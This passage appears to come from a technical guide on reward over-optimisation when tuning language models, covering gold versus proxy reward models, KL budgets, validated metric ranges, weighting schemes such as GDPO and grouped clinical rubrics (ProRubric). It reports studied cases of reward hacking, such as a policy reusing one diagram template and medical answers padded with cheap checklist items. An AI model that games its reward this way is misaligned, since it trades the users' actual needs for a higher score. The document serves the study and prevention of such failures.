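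Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n selection for the same improvement, so a safe KL distance for one method is a poor guide to the other. The two methods looked much more alike when Gao, Schulman and Hilton plotted the gold score against the small model's score instead of KL divergence, which is a good reason to put the metric itself on the horizontal axis.

The main weakness of the design is that the gold model is itself a proxy for what people want. The experiments measure how far a small reward model departs from this larger one, so they miss any way the larger one departs from human intentions. Gao, Schulman and Hilton also warn that reward models may be more similar to one another than to people.

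### What work since 2025 has added

Researchers now use the best-of-n version of the experiment to test new reward models. *APLOT* (2025), which proposes a way of training them, ran it with a 27-billion-parameter gold model and 300 prompts unlike those in training. The gold score kept rising over the whole range of KL divergence tested, so it does not always peak within the range that a team cares about.

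The 2022 study found no clean rule for how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. Suppose that the true qualities of possible answers are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, that the policy may move a KL divergence of at most K, and that the designers have M comparisons. The expected gain can then be no larger than

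σ·√(2·min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The limit on K restricts how strongly the policy can select. The other limit arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and reveal nothing about the rest. The policy can do no better than pick the best relevant answer among those, and the best of many normal draws improves only very slowly as their number grows.

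According to this formula, the KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. A smaller budget gives up some of the gain the data could support, while a larger one adds risk without raising the achievable gain. With p = 1, going from 10,000 comparisons to a million raises the logarithm from 9.9 to 14.5 and the ceiling on the gain by only 21%. A budget of 9.9 may not be safe in practice, because the qualities of real answers aren't independent and normally distributed.

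Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest reward model, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold score, while log M explained 99.0% and M explained 57.1%. This is strong evidence that the benefit of more data grows very slowly, but weaker evidence for the exact formula. The experiments used no human labels, and instead of training policies they used best-of-n selection and reweighted sampled answers.

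Choosing a metric by its accuracy on a fixed set of examples, a common practice, may not select the best one to train against. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained language models to judge pairs of stories, then used these judges to train story-writing policies. Judges that reasoned before giving a verdict agreed with the gold model on existing stories more often than judges that gave only a verdict. But in seven of eight matched settings, the policies trained with verdict-only judges reached a higher peak gold-model score. One reasoning judge also produced better policies when its accuracy was 79.2% than later, when its accuracy was 82.3%. The two kinds of judge were trained differently, so the experiment doesn't show that reasoning caused the difference.

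The same experiments show how unreliable a gold model can be. This one was trained on Reddit votes on human stories and agreed with held-out votes 79% of the time, but nobody had checked it on stories written by the tuned policies. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the policy's highest-rated stage began with the same line. When Raychev and colleagues asked a different language model to compare the best stories from the two kinds of training, it preferred those from the verdict-only judges in 42 of 80 cases, close to chance. A gold model needs a validated range too, and a team that uses one should have people read a sample of outputs from the far end of the curve.

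### Separate ranges and the joint range

Validating each metric separately does not validate the combinations that a weighted score will reward. Suppose a score has ten independent metrics, each within its validated range for 90% of the data. All ten are within their ranges at once for 0.9^10, or about 35%, of the data. The table gives the share for other cases.

| Number of metrics | Each in range for 90% | Each in range for 95% | Each in range for 99% |
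|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81% | 90% | 98% |
| 5 | 59% | 77% | 95% |
| 10 | 35% | 60% | 90% |
| 20 | 12% | 36% | 82% |

The ranges of the ten metrics form a ten-dimensional box, and the data do not fill it evenly. If each metric is in the top tenth of its range for 10% of outputs, and the metrics are independent, only one output in ten billion has all ten there. A validation study of a few thousand outputs will therefore almost certainly contain none from that corner, which is one of 1,024. This is a problem because optimising a linear score pushes the system towards corners.

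Real metrics are seldom independent, so the share of data inside all ten ranges can be higher or lower than independence would imply. It can reach 90% if the same unusual outputs fall outside every range, and it drops to zero if each metric fails on a different tenth of the data. Correlation also leaves some combinations of values with almost no data. For instance, long answers tend to be more complete, so hardly any answer is both very brief and very complete, and a policy that scores high on both has probably found a flaw in one of the metrics. The turning point of one metric can also shift with the level of another.

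Designers should therefore count how many validation outputs lie inside all the ranges at once, and record each output as a point with ten coordinates instead of keeping ten separate lists. They can then see whether a new output has any neighbours among the outputs that somebody has checked. They should also collect extra outputs with the combinations that the weighted score favours most, since tuning will head there first. (Climate modellers more often work from the other side and rule out regions that observations contradict.)

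### The applicability domain in molecular design

Chemists often use software to predict the properties of molecules that nobody has made, so they have long asked whether a new molecule is similar to any in the data. The *applicability domain* of such a predictor is the region of chemical space where its predictions reach a given level of reliability. A program that generates molecules and keeps those with the best predictions will tend to leave this region. Earlier generators, for example, produced unstable or overly complicated molecules that looked nothing like existing drugs.

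When there are several predictors, each has its own domain because each was trained on different molecules. One earlier strategy merged the domains, but a molecule could then qualify because it resembled the permeability data, even if the predictor of drug activity had not been trained on anything similar. Keeping the domains separate avoids this, but they may not overlap if the designers require high reliability from every predictor. The designers can't tell whether the domains overlap until they have tried to design molecules that fall within all of them.

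Yoshizawa, Ishida and colleagues (2025), in *A data-driven generative strategy to avoid reward hacking in multi-objective molecular design*, built a system called DyRAMO to find workable levels automatically. It measures similarity by listing the small structural fragments in two molecules and dividing the number that they share by the number that occur in either. The result runs from 0 to 1. A molecule is in a predictor's domain if its similarity to at least one training molecule reaches a chosen reliability level. DyRAMO then repeats three steps:

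1. It sets a reliability level for each predictor, which fixes the domains.
2. A generator designs molecules. A molecule inside all the domains earns a reward based on its predicted properties, and a molecule outside any of them earns zero.
3. DyRAMO scores the round by multiplying two numbers, one for how high the reliability levels were and one for the average reward of the best 10% of molecules.

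A search method called Bayesian optimisation uses the scores so far to choose the next set of levels to try. With three properties and 80 possible levels for each, there are 512,000 combinations, but each run tried only 40 of them.

Yoshizawa and colleagues applied DyRAMO to drugs that block EGFR, a protein that several cancer drugs target. They wanted molecules that inhibit the protein strongly, resist breakdown in the body and pass through cell membranes. The search selected reliability levels of 0.66 for inhibition, 0.55 for stability and 0.43 for permeability. It reached a score of about 0.38, while randomly chosen levels scored between 0 and 0.2. Many of the designed molecules contained quinazoline, a structure typical of known EGFR inhibitors. When the same generator ran without reliability limits, the predicted properties also rose, but the molecules were far from the training data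 and looked nothing like known inhibitors.

In a further test, the researchers removed the approved EGFR drugs from the predictors' training data, and DyRAMO still produced one of them, gefitinib. This is encouraging because independent evidence shows that gefitinib works. However, the generator may have seen gefitinib before, which weakens the test. It had learned from about 224,000 molecules in a public database, and the researchers removed the drugs only from the predictors' data. For the new molecules, the evidence of good properties consists of predictions and the molecules' resemblance to known drugs.

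DyRAMO had more trouble with many objectives. When Yoshizawa and colleagues raised the number of properties from three to 13, most of the reliability levels it found were low. This is to be expected, since each extra domain shrinks the overlap and the search has to lower the levels to find any molecules. Designers can choose where to accept less reliability. When the researchers prioritised inhibition, its average reliability level rose from 0.53 to 0.63.

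Similarity to known cases is an imperfect guide to a metric's reliability. Two nearly identical molecules can have very different effects, which chemists call an activity cliff. Text has the same problem, since "take this with alcohol" and "never take this with alcohol" differ by one word. A trusted domain based on similarity therefore catches strange outputs but misses wrong ones that look familiar.

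A strict domain excludes good designs along with bad ones. A molecule of an entirely new type scores zero, however well it would work, because no training molecule resembles it. Loosening the similarity requirement readmits such molecules, but it also admits those that merely exploit the predictor's errors, and the predictor can't distinguish between the two. The solution is to measure the property for some of the excluded molecules, by experiment or physical simulation, and add the results to the training data. This is expensive, but it enlarges the domain without loosening the requirement.

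*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) applies a similar idea to language models. A KL penalty keeps the policy near its starting point, but the paper points out that this is different from keeping it where the reward model has relevant training data. The two regions overlap mainly near the start. The paper's method explicitly models the region covered by the training data, and in its experiments the gold reward rose steadily along with the proxy. The paper also found that holding the proxy reward near a fixed threshold did not stop the gold reward from changing, so a range of metric values alone can be too crude a guide to where a metric can be trusted.

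### Measuring again after tuning

Tuning changes the policy, so validation data collected beforehand no longer describe its outputs. Designers should collect new outputs from the tuned policy, measure how well they meet the goal and add the results to the plot. If the metric still tracks the goal on these outputs, the validated range now includes them. If it doesn't, designers can retrain the metric on the new data and tune the policy again.

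Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) simulated four rounds of this cycle in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. In each round, a 7-billion-parameter gold model compared new answers from the latest policy, and a small reward model was trained on the comparisons. A 410-million-parameter policy was then trained against that reward model. The gap between the reward model and the gold model narrowed from round to round. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200, but by the fourth it stayed positive at such distances. Training the reward model on comparisons from all the rounds worked better than using only the latest. Most of the benefit came in the first three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

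Gao, Schulman and Hilton had predicted diminishing returns of this kind. If their reinforcement learning formula holds in every round and distances add across rounds, splitting a total distance d into k rounds adds β·d·log k to the final gold score. Going from one round to two then adds 0.69·β·d, while going from three to four adds only 0.29·β·d. The simulation does not directly test this, because its most successful version returned to the original policy at the start of each round.

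That return to the original policy mattered. When Wolf and colleagues instead continued from the latest policy, it failed to recover from earlier over-optimisation, and its average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds, even though the reward model had new data. A team that discovers a turning point too late should therefore go back to an earlier version of the system as well as correcting the metric. Its new measurements should also cover the highest-scoring outputs separately, because Wolf and colleagues found that the distributions of proxy and gold scores drifted apart again at high KL divergence, which a comparison of average scores did not reveal.

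## Setting the weights

Once designers know the range in which each metric tracks the goal, they have to decide how much of one metric they would give up for more of another. The weights express this decision as exchange rates. In the chat assistant's score, helpfulness has a weight of 0.4 and approval a weight of 0.2, so one unit of helpfulness is worth two units of approval. Doubling all four weights leaves every exchange rate unchanged, but it halves the strength of any KL penalty relative to the score.

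A weighted sum has fixed rates of exchange between metrics, but the rates people would accept usually depend on the metrics' levels. The company might give up 0.1 of safety for a more helpful answer when safety is 0.95, but not when it is 0.5. Designers should therefore choose rates that suit the levels they expect the tuned system to reach.

### Stated and effective weights

A metric's scale affects how much it influences the tuning, as do the gaps in judges' scores that Fan and colleagues measured. Suppose the company measured brevity in words saved instead of on a scale from 0 to 1. With a weight of 0.1, cutting 100 words would add 10 points to the score, while the largest possible gain in safety would add 0.3.

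Putting every metric on a scale from 0 to 1 solves that problem, but scores on some metrics can still vary more than scores on others, which gives those metrics extra influence on the total. Suppose helpfulness and approval have equal weights, but among the assistant's answers to a typical prompt, helpfulness has a standard deviation of 0.05 and approval has one of 0.20. If the two are independent, approval accounts for 94% of the variance in their sum, so it mostly determines how the answers rank. *MO-GRPO* (2025) reports that GRPO, a widely used training method, has this kind of bias towards the metrics with the highest variance.

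The right weight for a metric also depends on how easy the metric is to improve. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on maths problems, with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. They kept the correctness weight at 1 and varied the length weight. Cutting the length weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of over-long answers on AIME, a hard maths competition, by at most 1.3 percentage points. The share clearly rose only when the weight was cut to 0.25. Shortening an answer is much easier than getting it right, so the model shortened its answers even when the reward for doing so was halved.

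### A weight sweep in the two-metric example

In the earlier example with two metrics, a small change in the weights can abruptly change what the system does. The metrics share a budget, x1 + 3·x2 ≤ 3, and raising either one helps the goal up to a value of 1 and harms it beyond that. Let the second metric have weight w and the first 1 − w. Using the whole budget on x1 gives (3, 0) and a score of 3(1 − w), while using it all on x2 gives (0, 1) and a score of w. The two scores are equal when w is 0.75, so the system switches from x1 to x2 as w passes that value.

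| w | Optimum without caps | True value | Optimum with caps at 1 | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | (3, 0) | −3 | (1, 0.67) | 1.67 |
| 0.74 | (3, 0) | −3 | (1, 0.67) | 1.67 |
| 0.75 | any full use of the budget | −3 to 1.67 | any full use within the caps | 1 to 1.67 |
| 0.76 | (0, 1) | 1 | (0, 1) | 1 |
| 0.90 | (0, 1) | 1 | (0, 1) | 1 |

A designer who raises w from 0.50 to 0.74 sees no change and may conclude that the weight is unimportant. At 0.76 the system drops x1 altogether, and the true value jumps from −3 to 1. Without caps, the balanced point (1, 0.67), which has the highest true value, maximises the score only at the exact tie, where (3, 0) scores just as well. With caps, the worst weight lowers the true value by only 0.67, so in this example finding the right range for each metric matters more than finding the right weight. A KL penalty, or a penalty that rises with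 each metric, would make the switch more gradual.

Some good options can't be reached with any set of weights. Suppose a system can produce only three kinds of answer, with metric values of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.45, 0.45). All three are on the Pareto front, since moving from one to another always worsens a metric. But if the weights add up to 1, the balanced answer always scores 0.45, while the better of the other two scores at least 0.5. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains that this happens because a weighted sum finds only the parts of the front that bulge outwards and misses any hollows. Designers who want an option in a hollow have to replace the sum with another rule.

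### When extra weight backfires

Giving a metric more weight can even lower it. Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev (2026), in *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning*, trained language models to turn written descriptions of business processes into diagrams. Software scored each diagram from 0 to 1 in three respects:

- Syntactic quality is the average score on 16 rules of the diagram notation.
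- Pragmatic quality is how easy the diagram should be to read, based on 15 measures of size and complexity.
- Semantic quality is how closely the diagram matches a reference diagram, based on seven measures of similarity.

The researchers used two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 14B. In the main comparison, they first trained each model to imitate 1,552 example diagrams, then used reinforcement learning on the same descriptions. The reward was a weighted sum of the three scores, or −1 if the output was not a valid diagram. They weighted the scores either equally or with 60% on one and 20% on each of the others. The table shows average scores on 105 new descriptions, counting only valid diagrams.

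| Model and weighting | Syntactic | Pragmatic | Semantic | Valid diagrams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, imitation only | 0.824 | 0.794 | 0.561 | 36 |
| Llama, equal weights | 0.926 | 0.934 | 0.594 | 102 |
| Llama, 60% syntactic | 0.662 | 0.884 | 0.551 | 82 |
| Llama, 60% pragmatic | 0.871 | 0.813 | 0.593 | 82 |
| Llama, 60% semantic | 0.801 | 0.822 | 0.564 | 38 |
| Qwen, imitation only | 0.869 | 0.807 | 0.595 | 78 |
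| Qwen, equal weights | 0.888 | 0.923 | 0.567 | 101 |
| Qwen, 60% syntactic | 0.881 | 0.930 | 0.585 | 99 |
| Qwen, 60% pragmatic | 0.812 | 0.946 | 0.592 | 102 |
| Qwen, 60% semantic | 0.816 | 0.962 | 0.548 | 92 |

With Llama, giving one score more weight lowered that score compared with equal weights, in all three attempts. The syntactic score fell most, from 0.926 to 0.662, which is lower than before reinforcement learning. The results with Qwen were somewhat better. Extra weight on pragmatic quality raised it by 0.023, but lowered syntactic quality by 0.079 on descriptions for which both versions produced valid diagrams. Extra weight on semantic quality slightly lowered it and raised pragmatic quality.

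Rombach and colleagues offer two explanations. The training method compares four candidate diagrams for each description. If one score has 60% of the weight and the candidates hardly differ on it, the comparison is mostly noise and the model drifts. The three scores also depend on the same diagram, so changes that raise one score can lower the others by damaging the diagram's structure. For Qwen, it probably also matters that pragmatic quality is easy to improve, since simplifying a diagram nearly always raises it. When the researchers removed the penalty for invalid diagrams, Qwen's pragmatic score reached 0.964 and its syntactic score fell to 0.750, with almost no variation between descriptions. It was apparently using one simple template for every description. These explanations fit the results, but the study did not test them directly.

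The Llama result for semantic weighting is weak evidence, since only 38 of its 105 outputs were valid and the scores cover only those. Each model also wrote only one diagram per description. Llama's syntactic scores differed by 0.059 between two mathematically identical versions of the equal-weight reward, so differences of that size may be due to chance or software details. The drop to 0.662 is more than four times as large.

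Rombach and colleagues recommend equal weights as the default, but their own results show that how well this works depends on the starting model. For Llama without the imitation stage, equal weights gave a syntactic score of 0.664. Putting 60% of the weight on semantic quality raised that score to 0.867 and also improved the pragmatic and semantic scores. Designers can reasonably start from equal weights, but they should check every metric after changing one weight.

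### Normalising metrics before adding them

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) has the model write a group of answers to the same prompt and scores them all. It then subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores. The result, called the *advantage*, determines how strongly training encourages or discourages that answer.

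With several metrics, the usual practice is to add the scores and then normalise the total, which discards information. Suppose two answers are judged on two yes-or-no metrics. If their totals are 0 and 1, the average is 0.5, the standard deviation is about 0.71, and the advantages are −0.71 and 0.71. If their totals are 0 and 2, the average and the standard deviation both double, and the advantages are again −0.71 and 0.71. The model gets the same training signal whether the better answer passed on one metric or both.

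Liu and colleagues propose GDPO, which normalises each metric separately within the group and then adds the results. In the first case, only one metric differs between the answers, so the advantages are still −0.71 and 0.71. In the second case, both differ, so the advantages are −1.41 and 1.41. GDPO then normalises once more across the whole training batch, so that the signal doesn't grow with the number of metrics.

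Leaving out the division by the standard deviation would also distinguish the two cases, but it worked badly in a test on tool use. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way never produced the required format. The same model formatted its output correctly in 76.3% of cases with ordinary GRPO and 80.7% with GDPO. Its accuracy was 30.2% with GRPO and 32.8% with GDPO, averaged over five runs.

The gains on maths were larger for some models. Before training, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B solved 29.8% of AIME problems, but 91.5% of its answers exceeded the length limit. After GRPO, it solved 23.1% and exceeded the limit in 10.8% of cases. After GDPO, it solved 29.4%, almost as many as before training, and exceeded the limit in 6.5% of cases. However, Qwen3-4B was slightly more accurate with GRPO on two of the five maths tests. When Liu and colleagues trained a coding model on three rewards, GDPO reduced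 bugs and over-long answers but left pass rates about the same. Later papers have adopted GDPO, including *APE* (2026), which trains models to improve prompts for image generators, and *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026).

After normalisation, the weights set an exchange rate between standard deviations instead of raw units. If the company wants one unit of helpfulness to count as much as two units of approval, and the standard deviations are still 0.05 for helpfulness and 0.20 for approval, the weights on the normalised metrics should be in the ratio 2 × 0.05 to 1 × 0.20, or 1 to 2. Approval therefore needs the larger weight. The standard deviations differ between prompts, so the exchange rate in raw units does too. Normalising each metric separately can also magnify trivial differences. In a group of two answers, safety values of 0.98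 and 0.99 produce the same advantages as values of 0.2 and 0.9.

Differences in difficulty remain after normalisation, and the length-weight experiment gave much the same result with GDPO as with GRPO. Liu and colleagues got better control by giving the length reward only to correct answers, which changes the rule for combining the metrics. With GDPO, the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on AIME then rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, while the share of over-long answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. With this change, lowering the length weight steadily increased the share of over-long answers.

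### Sweeps and elicited trade-offs

The most direct way to choose weights is a sweep, in which designers train the system with several sets of weights and keep the set that does best on a held-out measure of the goal. Each set needs its own training run. Four metrics have three independent ratios, so trying five values of each takes 125 runs. Measuring the results is also expensive. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models with a cheap AI judge. They checked the models with a stronger judge only periodically, because it cost 20 times as much.

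In a sweep, whoever designs the held-out measure makes the value judgement. If the experts who rate the assistant's answers don't mind long ones, the winning weights will not reward brevity, even if users prefer short answers. Part of the best run's lead over the other 124 is also luck, so the company should confirm the result with fresh ratings.

Designers can also ask people directly for exchange rates. For example, the company could show its experts pairs of answers and ask how much helpfulness they would give up for a given gain in safety. This takes some expert time but no training runs, and it records who made the value judgement, so that others can challenge it. The experts' answers may be inconsistent, but the company can check for this. If they value one unit of helpfulness at two units of approval, and one unit of approval at two units of brevity, they should value one unit of helpfulness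 at four units of brevity when asked separately.

Elicited rates are still only stated weights. The company has to convert them if it normalises the metrics, and it can't know how the system will respond until after training. A sensible compromise is to elicit the rates first and then sweep a few values around them, which takes far fewer than 125 runs.

### Weights that change during training

Fixed weights keep rewarding a metric after it has stopped improving, so some methods adjust the weights during training. Lu and colleagues propose two such methods, the first for designers who have already chosen weights. After each training step, it checks whether the model has reached a combination of metric values that extends the Pareto front found so far. If not, it multiplies the total reward by 0.5. If so, it uses a larger factor, up to 2. The ratios between the weights stay the same, so the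 designers still decide how much each metric matters relative to the others.

Lu and colleagues tested this on maths problems with rewards for accuracy, brevity and clarity. With a simple training method called REINFORCE and half the weight on accuracy, average accuracy rose from 78.9% to 80.5%, and brevity and clarity improved slightly. With equal weights, accuracy fell from 79.8% to 78.8%. They also report gains with GRPO, but these are harder to interpret. Yang and colleagues prove that when GRPO divides by the standard deviation, any factor that is the same for every answer in a group cancels. Lu and colleagues' first method should therefore have had no effect with GRPO, unless they left out that division.

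The second method is for designers who have stated no preferences. It estimates how much training on each objective contributes to overall improvement and gives more weight to those that contribute more. In plots for one model, it beat three fixed weightings on all three objectives. But the trade-off is then set by a rule about learning progress, and the objectives that are easiest to improve may not be the ones users need most.

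Weights can also change on a schedule during training. Lan, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards*, trained models on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with expert-written rubrics. They sorted the criteria into five groups, such as accuracy and completeness, and rewarded only one group at a time. The final score rose from 0.690 to 0.716 for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 0.762 to 0.788 for a 14-billion-parameter model. The order of the groups affected the results, so designers have to choose an order or search for one. The scores came from held-out prompts with the same kind of rubric, so they may not reveal over-optimisation.

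Lan and colleagues attribute the gain to lower variance. Summing averages out differences between answers, and in their data the total had a variance of 0.10, compared with 0.16 to 0.20 for the separate groups. Lower variance can't be the whole explanation, because GRPO rescales each group of answers to the same spread.

Adaptive weights may make over-optimisation worse. Yang and colleagues tested POW3R, a method that shifts weight towards the criteria on which a model's answers differ most. On medical questions, their stronger judge gave the resulting model an average score of 27.0 late in training, compared with 28.2 for fixed weights. The best scores during training were nearly equal, at 31.0 and 31.2, so the harm came from a steeper decline afterwards. Yang and colleagues suspect that POW3R concentrates the pressure on the very criteria that the model is learning to exploit. Their own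 method does the opposite, ignoring a random subset of criteria at each step, and when it ignored about half of them the late score was 30.1. The gap between POW3R and fixed weights is small, but it is a reason to judge adaptive weights by a measure outside the score. (Another family of methods learns the weights as Lagrange multipliers, which enforce limits on individual metrics.)

### Matching the reward levels of demonstrations

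Designers can avoid choosing weights by showing the system what a good balance looks like. Rita, Strub and colleagues (2024), in *Countering Reward Over-optimization in LLM with Demonstration-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, score a human-approved example for each prompt and train the model to reach the same score instead of the highest possible one. The training reward is

−(score of the model's answer − score of the demonstration)²

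When there are several metrics, the method computes this quantity for each, puts the results on a common scale and adds them. An answer that scores far above the demonstration is penalised as much as one that scores equally far below it, so training does not reward the model for pushing a metric to extremes.

Rita and colleagues compared two ways to balance quality and length in summaries of Reddit posts, using a reward model to score quality. The demonstration summaries averaged 40 tokens and a quality score of 4.14. A sweep over length weights came close to these averages at a weight of 0.005, which gave 50 tokens and a score of 4.68. Matching the demonstrations gave 39 tokens and a score of 4.23 without a sweep. A separate AI judge found the two sets of summaries equally similar to the demonstrations overall.

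The main drawback is that every training prompt needs a demonstration. The experiment used about 22,000 prompts with summaries that annotators had preferred. The people who write or select the demonstrations make the value judgement instead, often without knowing it. If they favour short summaries because they are in a hurry, the model will learn to write short ones. The method also discourages answers that are better than the demonstrations if they score better on the metrics. A much worse answer can also have the same metric values as a good demonstration, so the designers still need to check the results against the goal.

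## Rules for combining metrics other than a weighted sum

In the earlier example with metric values of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.45, 0.45), no set of weights selects the balanced answer. Taking the minimum of the two metrics or multiplying them does. If we add a fourth answer, (0.9, 0.3), the minimum still selects the balanced answer, but the product selects the new one.

| Answer | Sum with equal weights | Minimum | Product |
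|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.45, 0.45) | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| (0.9, 0.3) | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

The minimum depends only on the weakest metric, so no gain elsewhere can make up for a loss there. Under the product, a gain in one metric can make up for a loss in another if it is proportionally large enough. For example, moving from the balanced answer, (0.45, 0.45), to (0.9, 0.3) doubles one metric and cuts the other by a third. This raises the product from about 0.20 to 0.27 but lowers the minimum from 0.45 to 0.3.

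Das and Dennis (1997), in *A closer look at drawbacks of minimizing weighted sums of objectives*, explain geometrically which options a weighted sum can miss. On a graph with one metric on each axis, options with the same weighted score lie on a straight line whose slope depends on the ratio of the weights. Maximising the score means sliding this line outwards until it touches the last option. Where the Pareto front bulges outwards, the right weights can make the line stop at any chosen point. Where the front curves inwards, the line can stop at the edges of the hollow but not at the options between them, whatever the weights.

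Das and Dennis also explain why a sweep of evenly spaced weights can cover a front badly even when it has no hollows. Suppose the best achievable value of one metric is 1 − x⁴, where x is the value of the other and runs from 0 to 1. A designer tries giving x weights of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. No run lands between x = 0 and x = 0.30, while the last three all land on x = 1. The weight determines the slope at which the line touches the front, and here the slope hardly changes near x = 0, so a small change in weight moves the result a long way.

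Hollows in the trade-off curve between metrics matter for individual answers but not for averages over many answers. Suppose a helpful but dangerous answer scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, a safe but useless answer scores 0 and 1, and a balanced answer scores 0.45 on both. A policy that gives each of the first two answers half the time averages 0.5 on both metrics, so it beats the balanced answer even if the designer takes the minimum of the two averages. Yet every user gets a bad answer. Designers should therefore apply the minimum or the product to each answer and average afterwards, which gives the alternating policy a score of 0 and the balanced answer a higher one.

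The minimum is sensitive to a single noisy metric. Suppose an answer deserves 0.8 on four metrics, and three are exact but the fourth has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.3. Averaging the four divides that error by four. Under the minimum, the noisy metric alone sets the score whenever it reads low, which is half the time. The minimum also requires all the metrics to be on a common scale. If a medical question needs a 400-word answer, brevity will always be the lowest metric, and training will optimise only brevity. The product fails when the starting policy nearly always gets zero on some metric, because nearly all its answers then score zero and the scores give training no basis for favouring the better ones.

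### Compensation in clinical rubrics

With a long checklist, cheap criteria can make up for a missed essential one. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* measured the damage in medical advice. The researchers used GRPO to train two open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, on medical questions, most of which had about 30 criteria. A judge model marked each criterion as met (s = 1) or not (s = 0), and the reward was the usual weighted sum, cut off below 0 and above 1:

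R = (sum of w·s over all criteria) / (sum of the positive weights)

They then scored the trained models in two ways. *Coverage* is the score on question-specific criteria from HealthBench, which resemble the training rubrics. *Appropriateness* is the score on physician-written criteria not used in training, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly. Training the smaller model raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 and lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. For the larger model, appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5. Most of the fall came early in training. When the researchers trained the smaller model again, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 of 300 steps.

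One test prompt was "My baby has a fever." The trained model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria. One criterion was that a referral should not be so wordy that it distracts the user from seeking care.

A weighted sum pays a fixed amount for each criterion, however hard it is to meet. A reminder to drink water can earn as much as a correct decision about whether the patient needs an ambulance, and the model finds the reminder far easier. The researchers' remedy, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of a medical protocol. A group earns its weight only if every criterion in it holds:

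R = (sum of W over the groups in which every criterion holds) / (sum of W over all groups)

Here W is the sum of the absolute weights of a group's criteria, and a criterion that describes a fault is met when the fault is absent. If the criteria hold independently, meeting one of them raises the expected score by W times the probability that the rest of its group is met. In a group of eight, that increase is 48% of W if the model meets each of the other seven 90% of the time, but under 1% of W if it meets each of them half the time.

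A language model also rewrites each group as a short description ending in a failure clause, a condition under which an answer gets no credit for that group, whatever else it contains. In one example, a patient has neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. The original rubric had 32 criteria with a total weight of 233, and listing urgent warning signs was worth 10, or about 4%. ProRubric sorted the criteria into four groups. An answer that doesn't advise urgent medical evaluation now loses the whole emergency group, which is worth 59, or 25%. It can still earn the other 75%, because the group scores are added. Lan and colleagues trained on one group of criteria at a time but kept a weighted sum within each group, so a high score on an easy criterion could still offset a low score on a hard one.

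#### Testing the reward before training

The researchers could see the faulty incentive before training. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and scored them again. The table shows the change in reward, in points out of 100.

| Edit | Weighted sum | Groups in the original wording | Groups with failure clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a checklist item without analysing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
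| Add a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase the answer | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

Under the weighted sum, an answer scores higher if it drops its key advice and mentions one more item. Grouping removes the credit for mentions, and the failure clauses penalise the needless test. But deleting the key advice lowers the score only slightly under all three rewards, possibly because an answer that already fails a group can't lose any more points there. Any team with a rubric can run this check instead of an expensive training run.

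#### Results and controls

The next table gives the scores of the smaller model, averaged over three training runs for each reward.

| Reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, critical criteria weighted more | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Groups in the original wording | 33.8 | 34.9 |
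| Groups with failure clauses | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| All criteria in one group | 33.5 | 36.9 |
| One overall score from the judge | 34.9 | 36.7 |

Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. Changing the weights recovered none of it, even though the researchers tripled the weight of critical criteria and gave no weight to formatting or duplicate criteria. Answers that were 42% shorter were hardly more appropriate, so length did not cause the loss. The training material did not cause it either, because a model that simply imitated example answers from the same source scored 66.3.

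The choice of judge affected the size of the effect but not its direction. The main judge was DeepSeek-V4-Pro. GPT-5.6-luna, a judge from another company, scored the untrained model 33.7 for appropriateness, the model trained on the weighted sum 14.4 and the model trained with ProRubric 20.3. When the two judges compared pairs of medical answers without seeing a rubric, both preferred the untrained model to the weighted-sum model, in 66% and 94% of the pairs they decided.

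A KL penalty helped the weighted sum only by nearly stopping learning. At β = 0.04, appropriateness recovered to 49.3, but coverage fell back to 28.4. The penalty worked better with grouping. At β = 0.01, ProRubric reached 48.0 for appropriateness and 30.5 for coverage, compared with 27.9 and 27.7 for the weighted sum. This is the most useful compromise in the study, but the researchers singled out these settings after seeing the results. At β = 0.04, ProRubric led in appropriateness by 4.3 points, less than the 5 they had required in advance.

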